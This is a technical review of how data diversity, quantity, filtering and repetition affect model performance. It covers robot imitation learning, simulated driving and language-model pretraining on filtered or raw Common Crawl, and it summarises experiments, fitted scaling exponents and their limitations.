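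*Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 datasets and tests whether different kinds of shift affect pretrained models differently. These models were competitive on tables with up to 100,000 training rows but fell behind conventional methods on larger tables and when the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals or countries. Testing on a later period did not significantly affect the pretrained models' ranking once the researchers accounted for table size and other features. Across all kinds of model, validation sets that imitated the test by holding out later periods or whole groups gave better results on average than random ones. The large and small tables concern different tasks, so the study cannot show what happens when a single table grows.

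## Robots in rooms and with objects they have not seen

A bank's table gains rows automatically from whatever happened that month, but somebody has to produce every example in a robot dataset. To teach a robot to pour a drink, a person performs the task repeatedly, either by steering a robot arm or by carrying a hand-held gripper with a camera on it. Each recording is a *demonstration*, and the robot's control program, called a *policy*, learns to copy the recorded movements. This is *imitation learning*. People can choose to record the next hundred demonstrations in the same kitchen or a new one, which lets them measure the effects of sample size and diversity separately.

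*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm.

### More rooms, more objects or more demonstrations

Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one environment, with one object in 32 environments, and with a different object in each of 32 environments. They made 120 demonstrations per condition, and most were usable.

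The researchers then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 conditions, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations. Every test used environments or objects that were not in the training data. A tester who did not know which policy was running gave each step of the task up to three points, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect performance scores 1.

Policies trained on demonstrations from a single environment-object pair scored 0.05 at pouring and 0.13 at placing the mouse, while those trained on 32 pairs scored 0.88 and 0.92. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of objects, environments or pairs.

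Extra demonstrations in the same conditions soon stopped helping. The widest test of this used 16 environments with four objects in each:

| Total demonstrations | Score for pouring | Score for placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations sixteenfold from 400 brought no improvement. Lin and colleagues did not measure, as a control, how in-distribution performance changed with more demonstrations, but the network was evidently large enough to do better, because it scored above 0.9 on both tasks when they trained it on 32 pairs. They also used more training steps for the larger training sets, so too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

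Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair each time. A second object in the same environment helped when there were few environments but made hardly any difference once there were 16. These results led to a recommendation to record 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in every one.

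Four people followed the recipe for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar environments with unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of trials with towels and 90% with chargers. Policies trained on similar amounts of data for the original tasks succeeded 85% of the time at pouring and 92.5% at placing the mouse. Each figure is an average over 40 trials, and the robot did poorly in some environments. In one, it succeeded at pouring in only two of five trials.

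### Two ways to spend the same demonstrations

The recipe needs 1,600 demonstrations, which a team could also collect by visiting 16 environments and recording 100 in each. The published scores allow a close comparison at about 1,800 demonstrations, along with some smaller budgets:

| Total demonstrations | Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
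| About 1,800 | 32 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| About 1,800 | 16 | 114 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| About 900 | 32 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| About 900 | 8 | 114 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| About 450 | 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| About 230 | 32 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| About 230 | 8 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

At 1,800 demonstrations, doubling the number of environments cut the shortfall by about two thirds for both tasks. 450 demonstrations from 32 environment-object pairs did at least as well as 1,800 from 16 pairs. Moving to a new room takes extra time, but the move would have to be very slow to cancel the benefit of needing a quarter as many demonstrations.

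At the smallest budget in the table, training on more pairs does not consistently help. Seven demonstrations per pair were too few for pouring, and a policy trained on only 8 pairs did better, though the 8-pair policy did worse at placing the mouse. Apparently, a policy first needs enough examples to learn the movement, and after that, more variety helps more than additional demonstrations per pair.

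The small number of demonstrations is also a little misleading, because the 32 rooms were enough for a network that had already learned a great deal about what things look like. Lin and colleagues started from DINOv2, an image network already trained on a huge collection of pictures, and adjusted it during their own training. On the pouring task, their standard policy scored 0.90, while a policy whose image network was the same size but started from random values scored 0.03 with the same demonstrations.

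### New scenes do not teach new grasps

A team with a limited budget has to choose which kinds of diversity to add to its training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, adding environments and adding objects both helped, but the experiment either tested each on new examples of its own kind or varied the two together. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) varied environments and objects separately and tested on new examples of both.

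The simulated robots learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy practises a task and improves from its own successes and failures. They started with a general-purpose policy that could pick up household objects about 30% of the time. In one series of training runs, the policy practised with a single object in a growing number of scenes, and in the other with a growing number of objects, each in one scene.

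Training the policy in more scenes improved its performance in new scenes, but even training in 16 scenes hardly improved its performance with new objects. Training with more objects improved its performance with new objects. It also helped in new scenes, though less than training in varied scenes did.

Each added scene or object also added 200 practice attempts. But the 3,200 attempts from 16 scenes barely improved performance with new objects, so the amount of data alone cannot explain the gain from varied objects. Korniak and colleagues suggest that a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object can require a different grip. For example, a policy trained only to lift boxes has not practised gripping a knife, even if it has trained in many kitchens.

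Practice also helped more when the objects were similar. Practice with a spatula, for example, improved handling of an unseen knife more than practice with a box did. When the researchers increased objects and scenes together to 144 combinations, their best method raised success with unseen objects by up to 39 percentage points on average. But it succeeded with unseen wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original policy. Another method, which left the policy unchanged and used what it had learned only to choose among the policy's proposed movements, succeeded with the bottles 44% of the time. Even fairly diverse practice can damage an existing skill, depending on the learning method.

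Scenes and skills had different effects in a test on real robots, too. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) took three samples of equal size from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations by one type of robot. They pretrained a policy on each sample, then trained each policy further on the same demonstrations of four test tasks, including wiping a table and making a sandwich.

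| Pretraining sample, each a tenth of the collection | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the demonstrations from a tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| All the demonstrations from a tenth of the tasks, chosen for relevant skills | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |

Without any pretraining, the score was 0.28. The sample chosen for relevance did worse than the varied sample, even though it contained more demonstrations of skills that the test tasks needed (71% against 59%). A short list of skills such as "pick" and "pour" was evidently a poor measure of relevance. With visual distractions, or with new objects and surroundings, the varied sample beat the sample with few scenes by 0.13 and the sample with few tasks by 0.08 or 0.09.

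### Adding night to a driving program's training

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026), a study of simulated driving, complicates the idea that varying one feature of the training data helps mainly with changes in that feature. It describes each drive by its scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Mallak and Maalouf trained one driving policy only on rural roads on dry summer days, and another on those roads by day and by night.

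Neither policy had trained in a city. On dry summer days in the city, the first succeeded 60.6% of the time and the second 70.1%, even though the condition added to the second policy's training was darkness. The first policy also did better in the city at night (84.8%) than by day, so something about city streets in daylight seems to have misled it. Training at night may have made the second policy rely less on whatever that was, but Mallak and Maalouf did not test for a cause.

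With the broader training, success fell slightly in other conditions, from 100% to 98.3% on the original rural roads and by two to four points in two kinds of rainy city traffic. Each condition had 100 simulated drives, so differences that small could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the second policy trained on more driving in total, so the 9.5-point gain is weaker evidence for diversity than the robot experiments that held the number of demonstrations fixed.

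A third policy, which also trained on dry summer days in the city, fits the simpler pattern. Its success in summer rain in the city was 93.1%, compared with 80.7% for the policy trained only on rural days.

According to the same study, increasing the training set from five recorded drives to fourteen raised average out-of-distribution success by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. But the five drives were from spring and the fourteen were from summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4%, so increasing the number of summer drives to fourteen added only 4.8 points. A policy trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, which was higher than the result from five spring drives.

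### Robot bodies and human demonstrators

Shi and colleagues tested whether a policy must train on many types of robot before it can control a new one, as many teams have assumed. They compared a policy pretrained on AgiBot World, which contains one type of robot, with a policy of the same design pretrained on a collection from 22 types. They then trained both further on robots that AgiBot World does not contain.

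On a simulated arm that was among the 22 types, the policy pretrained on many types of robot did slightly better after 125 new demonstrations per task. The two policies were level at 250, and the single-robot policy was ahead with more. On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot policy scored 0.43 on average and the other 0.38, although the single-robot policy was clearly worse at folding shorts. Pretraining on many types of robot was therefore unnecessary in these cases. The comparison cannot show whether it did any harm, because the two collections also differ in their tasks and in how carefully people recorded them.

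Variety among demonstrators can make a robot's policy worse. Suppose two people move a slice of bread along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. If the policy has to predict the next second of movement from a camera image, the two recordings provide different targets for the same image. The difference in speed therefore acts like noise in the labels, whereas new rooms extend coverage by adding new inputs.

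Shi and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the usual speed for each camera view, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match it. They didn't correct differences in the path, since reaching around an obstacle from the left or the right can be equally good. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as pretraining on two and a half times as many demonstrations. They never varied the number of demonstrators, so the gain measures the harm from inconsistent speed, including inconsistency within one person's recordings. The correction would be wrong for a game like table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

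More demonstrators did help when models had to predict people's hand movements instead of controlling a robot. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on recordings from head-mounted cameras. With two hours of T-shirt folding in one scene, predictions for a new person improved as the number of people in the training data rose from 1 to 16. Adding scenes similarly improved predictions in new scenes, but more data per scene added little once each scene had a moderate amount. Training on many people was useful because the models had to predict how a new person would move, whereas a robot only has to fold the shirt.

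In Punamiya and colleagues' tests on real robots, eight hours of varied human recordings did not significantly improve performance. Neither did recordings that matched the robot's own task and surroundings, but combining the two kinds did. With two hours of matched recordings in the training data, performance rose as the varied recordings increased from two hours to eight. Adding human data generally improved results on three different robots, but one robot got worse at packing groceries, possibly because its arms forced it to use a different technique from the one people used.

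### Thousands of hours

Larger collections give similar results, although the slopes of their learning curves are easy to misread. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a robot and estimate how many more seconds it needs to finish its task. They reduced their full collection of about 1.7 million recordings in two ways, keeping either a fraction of the recordings of every task or all the recordings of a fraction of the tasks. Both methods left a similar number of recordings. They then measured the model's error on tasks that were in neither kind of reduced collection.

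As they added recordings of the same tasks, the error levelled off almost at once. As they added tasks, it kept falling. Both curves end at the same full collection, so the flat curve is actually the better one at small sizes. A small fraction of the recordings from every task gave nearly the same error as the whole collection. (The study measured errors in time estimates here, and a policy's success could depend on the data differently.)

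In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured success at robot tasks directly, though in simulation. They pretrained models on 100 to 10,000 hours of first-person video with recorded hand movements. They then trained each model on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 tasks, all with a plain background and fixed lighting. In a further experiment, they compared adding new tasks and scenes along with more hours of video against adding only hours to a collection that already had all the tasks and scenes.

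| Test conditions | Gain in success per tenfold increase in hours | Extra gain per tenfold increase when tasks and scenes also grew |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the robot demonstrations | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 15.9 points | 4.7 points |
| New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height | 10.2 points | 4.5 points |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a team should increase diversity and hours together. But both series in the further experiment end at the same 5,000 hours of video, so one is steeper because it starts lower. At 100 hours, the steeper series covered 62 tasks and the other covered 2,288. If the fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the broader collection was about 8 points ahead at 100 hours in each of the two unfamiliar settings. A team that can record only 100 hours should therefore spread them over as many tasks and scenes as it can.

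The extra gains in the last column are less than half of the total gains, so more hours apparently helped even when the tasks and scenes stayed the same. Lin and colleagues instead found an early plateau, but the amounts of data per task were very different. A hundred hours spread over 2,288 tasks is less than three minutes per task, which is probably too little to have reached a plateau.

The comparison between sizes is imperfect because Ma and colleagues used more computing power for the larger collections and chose the best version of each model separately for each test, based on its results on that test. When they added 45,900 hours of human video to a fixed 14,600 hours of robot data, the average success rate of physical robots on 20 tasks, without task-specific training, rose from 20.0% to 30.5%.

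### Whether the exponents carry over

A power law would be most useful for planning if its exponent were the same for every task and robot. A team could then collect data in a few rooms and calculate how many more it needs. Fitting a line to the logarithms of Lin and colleagues' published scores gives these exponents for the shortfall:

| What increased | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
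| Objects, in one environment | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Environments, with one object | −0.84 | −0.47 |
| Environment-object pairs | −0.58 | −0.68 |

Each doubling of the environments removed about 44% of the shortfall for pouring but only 28% for the mouse. Some of that difference may be noise, because each line is fitted to six scores, each from 40 trials, and a change of a few points near a perfect score alters the slope considerably.

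Other measurements vary even more. Shi and colleagues found an exponent of −0.08 when they increased the pretraining data, so each doubling removed about 5% of the shortfall. When they instead increased the demonstrations of a test task, the exponent was −0.67 for wiping a table and −0.36 for making a sandwich, with the same type of robot and the same policy design. Correcting the speed of the demonstrations changed the exponent for wiping a table to −1.01 and hardly affected the one for making a sandwich. When Ma and colleagues used a different model design, the average gain with new backgrounds was about 9 points instead of 16 for each tenfold increase in hours.

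These studies do not show whether the same exponents hold across tasks and robots. They increased different things and scored the results differently, and none repeated one task on several robots while varying only the number of rooms.

The uncertainty matters most for forecasts far beyond the data. Lin and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.99 at placing the mouse would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, but they have not tested this. The same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200 pairs. Both figures assume no error floor, and six data points are too few to check that assumption.

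## Web text for language models: filter it, match it to the task or keep it all

A robotics team has to record every demonstration, but language model developers can start with far more text than they have the computing power to train on. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds at least 240 trillion tokens of text. Much of it is spam, menus and fragments, and developers usually discard most of the text before training. Whether this filtering improves the model depends largely on whether they run out of computing power or text first.

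### How a filter keeps about 1% of Common Crawl

Held's Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data* lists three common kinds of filter. In rule-based filtering, researchers write down what good text looks like. Perplexity filtering removes pages to which a small language model trained on good text assigns low probability. In classifier-based filtering, a lightweight classifier learns to imitate a more resource-intensive way of judging pages.

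DCLM-Baseline, an open training set from 2024, combines rules with a classifier. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied its steps to a random sample of Common Crawl and counted the tokens that remained:

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Those that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Those without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
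| Stop words | Those with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best-scoring RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates | 2.1% |

The scores in the last row come from fastText, a simple classifier that relies on which words occur in a page. It learns to distinguish good examples from ordinary RefinedWeb pages. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, the good examples are answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, plus a collection of instructions and responses called OpenHermes 2.5. Applied to all of Common Crawl, the procedure keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens, or between 1% and 2% of the total.

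This classifier measures how closely a page resembles helpful explanations, not whether the page is accurate. Its developers chose the good examples by trying several collections and comparing the resulting models on standard tests, so what they call quality is partly relevance to those tests.

### Why filtering helps until the clean text runs out

Training a language model takes about 6 × M × T arithmetic operations, where M is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and T is the number of training tokens. A budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations is enough to train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. DCLM-Baseline contains 190 times that many tokens, so a project with this budget can filter strictly and still train on 20 billion tokens without reusing text. Without a filter, much of the budget would go to text of little use.

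*TBDFiltering* (2026) trained every model on 172 billion tokens of web text. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than those trained on a random sample.

When the budget is larger than the filtered set, the model has to train on the same pages again. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarize the best-known result on this, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. Up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new text. Further passes bring useful gains until about the sixteenth, and the gains end at about 40. In the formula that both groups use, r passes over U different tokens are worth as much as

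$$U\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

new tokens, where r₁ controls how slowly repeated text loses its value. If r₁ is 15, for example, 4 passes are worth 3.7 times the dataset, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the dataset.

This formula levels off, but a real model can get worse when it starts to memorize its training text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by keeping the total number of training tokens fixed but drawing them from less text, repeated more times. Their smallest ordinary models got only slightly worse with up to eight passes over the same text. They also tested *mixture-of-experts* models, a design used in many recent large models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These began to get worse at four passes.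 They did better than ordinary models with up to 16 passes but worse with 32. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the damage, but no method did as well as training on new text throughout.

A model can usefully repeat a scarce kind of text more times if the rest of its training text is new. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues mixed limited amounts of German, mathematical or other text with plentiful general text. For example, if German makes up 5% of a run of 10 billion tokens and only 50 million different German tokens exist, the model goes through them ten times. The best number of passes through the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Jha and colleagues found that new web text also reduced the harm from repeating scientific papers, but not from repeating computer code, which resembles web text less.

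### A filtered tenth against the whole pool

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that the choice of filter should depend on the computing budget. They trained CLIP-style models on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. Their filter, modeled on the one behind the LAION dataset, used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image and kept the best-matching tenth.

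After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered tenth was 7.5 points more accurate on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the raw pool was ahead. By then, the model trained on filtered data had been through its data about 35 times, and the one trained on the raw pool only three or four times. Other degrees of filtering followed the same pattern. With 32 million examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but at 640 million the order was reversed.

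Goyal and colleagues explain this by assuming that repetition shrinks b, the exponent of the learning curve:

$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here k is the number of times the model has already trained on an example, and τ is the number of repetitions that halves the exponent. If filtered pairs start with twice the exponent of raw pairs, they lose their advantage over new raw pairs after τ repetitions.

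The figure of 450 million may not apply to larger pools. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other images, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that training on the raw pool might then take many more passes before it outperforms training on filtered data.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over an unfiltered set ten times as large. But when Jha and colleagues gave two models the same training budget, one pass over raw Common Crawl text worked better than 32 passes over the filtered DCLM-Baseline text. They think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably have beaten both.

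Sedova and colleagues tested such intermediate filters by combining general web text with the pages that the DCLM classifier scored highest. They measured prediction loss on the classifier's training examples. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 when the mix included the top 1% of pages and 2.33 when it included about the top 10%. In runs shorter than about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% worked better than the top 10%.

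In 2021, Gao reported in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suspected that because a filter's score only roughly measures usefulness, strict filtering favours pages that score well for other reasons.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model a given pool of text can produce if computing power is no obstacle. They defined the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model size M and number of training steps N can reach with it:

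$$\mathcal L^\star(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \text{loss}(D,M,N)$$

To estimate it, they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of computing power. They measured the average loss on a cleaned web collection, a set of educational web pages and a set of AI-written texts. This target distribution was much cleaner than the raw crawl, which should have favoured the filters.

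Training this way on all of Common Crawl is too expensive, so the researchers drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered those. This kept the size of each filtered set in realistic proportion to the raw text. On the smallest pool, they tried all five filters in the table above.

As the computing budget grew, the raw pool went from the worst choice to the best. With the 15-million-parameter model, it did worse than the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up, even after 100 billion training tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filters, and sooner in larger models. The lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool. Results on three sets of test questions were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

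DCLM-Baseline's 2.1% share of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, so the comparison may seem unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times that share. Training on the raw pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They then varied the size of the pool, using only RefinedWeb for comparison. For the billion-parameter model, the raw pool took the lead at about these points:

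| Tokens in the raw pool | Passes needed to beat RefinedWeb | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data. The 80-million-parameter model could still benefit from the raw text in the smallest pool, but in the largest pool RefinedWeb seemed likely to stay ahead no matter how long training lasted.

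Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest recent training runs, though they also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

They made the projection in two ways and got similar budgets, but for very different models. One version assumes four passes over the text. By the rule of 6 × M × T, a budget of 10³⁰ operations then implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. The similar budgets are therefore weak evidence that either version is right. Both also extend the results to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments.

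Duplicates add to the uncertainty. If a page has a thousand copies in Common Crawl, a random pool of 10 billion tokens will usually contain none of them, while the full crawl contains them all. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this but do not expect it to change their general conclusion. Many near-duplicates also remain in RefinedWeb, so it is unclear whether duplicates would move the crossing point closer or further away.

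### Adding junk on purpose

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. They made the first by inventing 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and stringing them together in random order. The second was real web pages from outside the pool, with the words of each page shuffled. In the most extreme mixture, shuffled pages outnumbered intact text by eight to one.

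Both shuffled pages and random strings made the smallest model worse, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on any mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme beat the model trained on the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens. Random strings mostly did little harm to large models, but they helped only slightly, and only when they made up a modest share of the data.

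The shuffled pages probably helped because they still contained information. If a program shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still appear close together. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, while the clean pages were being repeated. The result therefore shows that a large model can learn something from badly damaged text, but not that junk text is good for it.

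Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory of why size matters. A linear model of rank r can learn r independent patterns. Suppose the training data mix several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much each pattern contributes to the predictions. The lowest possible error, apart from noise, is then

$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2$$

Suppose learning the junk removes 3 units of error and learning the good text removes 1. A model with room for only one pattern reduces its error most by learning the junk, and makes no progress on the good text. A model with room for two learns both, so the junk does no damage. Transformers are far more complicated, but the theory matches the results for the small and large models.

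### Where bad text should still do harm

The theory requires the model to recognize the kind of text from the input. The model cannot do this on the first word of a page, because no earlier words show whether the page is shuffled. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on first tokens alone, the 330-million-parameter model trained with shuffled pages no longer had an advantage over the model trained on the clean pool. They consider this a minor problem, since most uses of a language model involve more than a few words.

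False statements in ordinary prose could matter more. A page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page, and a model trained on enough of them will presumably learn the wrong answer. In the terms used for other kinds of data, Mohri and colleagues expect language models to cope with covariate shift but not concept shift.

They analyse this case by assuming that a large model's confidence in an answer equals the share of similar training examples that give that answer. Let p be the share that are correct, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction t of the correct examples and a fraction f of the wrong ones. After filtering, the correct share is

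$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Filtering raises the share of correct examples only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the correct ones. If 90% of the examples are correct, a filter that keeps half of the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 95%. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct examples and 2% of the wrong ones lowers the share from 90% to 82%. A filter that selects for style could easily do this on a particular topic.

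To see how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four parts of a standard exam for language models: world religions, astronomy, college biology and medical genetics. An AI model then judged whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither, but supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones in every subject. This is reassuring for textbook facts, but the search covered few subjects and favoured questions with rare keywords. It is weak evidence about topics on which false claims are popular, and the researchers note that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories.

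Their crawl also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. They do not know whether the larger amounts of such text in newer crawls will do harm.

### Selecting pages that resemble a test

The Apple study instead selects text for chosen tasks. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, finds web pages that resemble questions from standard tests. The researchers used a language model to convert the questions and 10 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their content. They ranked the pages by similarity to each question and scored each page by its best rank, so a page that closely matched one question scored well even if it was unrelated to the rest. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognize high-scoring pages, applied it to the whole pool, and usually kept the top 10% of the tokens. To avoid giving away the answers, they used only the tests' training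 questions as targets.

They trained more than 500 models with this and other selection methods. When they targeted the selection at the ten tests used to judge the models, they needed only about a fifth of the computing power to reach the accuracy of models trained without selection. To match models trained on text chosen by DCLM-Baseline's classifier, they needed about 55% of the computing power on one pool and 40% on another. The targeted models did worse than DCLM-Baseline models on a broader set of tests that the selection had not targeted.

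The savings varied greatly between tests. On one pool, selecting data to target the ten tests cut the computing power needed to a tenth for a set of school science questions, but to just over half for a test of what pronouns refer to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular pages, as facts about photosynthesis are in pages about biology. Pronouns appear in almost any text.

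They also compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text. The best share grew with the computing budget C, measured in operations. For Nemotron-CC, a web collection that includes AI-rewritten pages, the fitted percentage was 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25. For RefinedWeb it was 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. These formulas give:

| Operations | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
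| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

Each tenfold increase in the compute budget multiplies the best share of data to keep by about 1.8 on Nemotron-CC and 1.4 on RefinedWeb. If these trends continued, keeping everything would be best from about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ on RefinedWeb. The RefinedWeb figure matches the one from Mohri and colleagues, probably by coincidence. The researchers caution that a power law may not hold near 100%, and a small change in the exponent would move the figure by several powers of ten.

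Repetition cannot explain these trends, because the Apple study assumed an unlimited supply of text. The researchers attribute them to larger models' ability to learn more from noisy and varied pages. When they kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the training tokens, the best share grew much more slowly. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that long training alone did not enable the smallest models to benefit from raw text.

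### Putting quality into a scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to put a price on quality by adding it to the usual formula for a language model's loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{M^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{T^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}+E$$

M and T are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the error floor. Q is the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1. In their experiments, Q was the share of training samples left intact. They damaged the other samples by replacing half of the tokens in each, with random tokens for language modelling and blanks for translation. They trained small models on datasets of three sizes, with from none to half of the samples damaged.

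| Training tokens | Loss with all samples intact | Loss with half of the samples damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 |

The fitted exponents determine how much extra data makes up for lower quality. To keep the loss the same when quality falls from 1 to Q, the number of tokens has to grow by a factor of Q^(−γ/β). For language modelling, both exponents were about 0.40, so a dataset with half of its samples damaged has to be twice as large. For translation, γ was 0.17 and β was 0.25, so a dataset with the same share of damaged samples has to be only 1.6 times as large.

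How well models tolerate damaged data depends on the ratio γ/β, which for language modelling is almost exactly 1. A billion tokens with half of the samples damaged are then worth the same as the 500 million tokens in the intact samples, so the damaged samples neither help nor hurt. In translation, damaged samples are worth about a quarter as much as intact ones. Subramanyam and colleagues interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate damage well, but γ has to be compared with β to judge that.

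Suppose a project has a billion tokens and half of the samples are damaged. A perfect filter would halve the computing power needed but leave the loss at 3.95. Replacing the damaged samples with intact ones would lower the loss to 3.82. If the project has no more intact text, filtering cannot lower the loss, and an imperfect filter that also removed some intact samples would raise it.

Real web text has no known value of Q, and a single number may not be enough to describe it. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 datasets from Common Crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models on them and fitted the scaling law without Q to each dataset. In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, lower quality only makes the data term larger, but Ardalani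 and colleagues found that their changes to the text affected both coefficients, both exponents and the error floor.

Datasets with larger exponents tended to have larger coefficients, so their loss started higher but fell faster. The curves for different datasets often crossed, so a filter that looks best in a trial with a small model may not be best for a large one. The ranking of the filters also depended considerably on which of 21 kinds of text, such as court opinions or computer code, the researchers used to measure the loss.

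They estimated from fitted curves that removing exact duplicates, which reduced the text by only 17%, cut the computing power needed for a given loss about a hundredfold. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate relies partly on extending the curves beyond the trained models. *InfoLaw* (2026) also found that conventional scaling laws fit well without repetition but have serious limitations once training involves repeated text and selection by quality.

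### Limited computing power and limited text

Mohri and colleagues fix the pool of text and let the computing power grow, while the Apple study fixes the computing power and assumes that text never runs out. A mediocre web page can be worth keeping when the pool is fixed, because the alternative is to repeat a better page that the model has already seen dozens of times. If text never runs out, the model can train on a new, better page instead.

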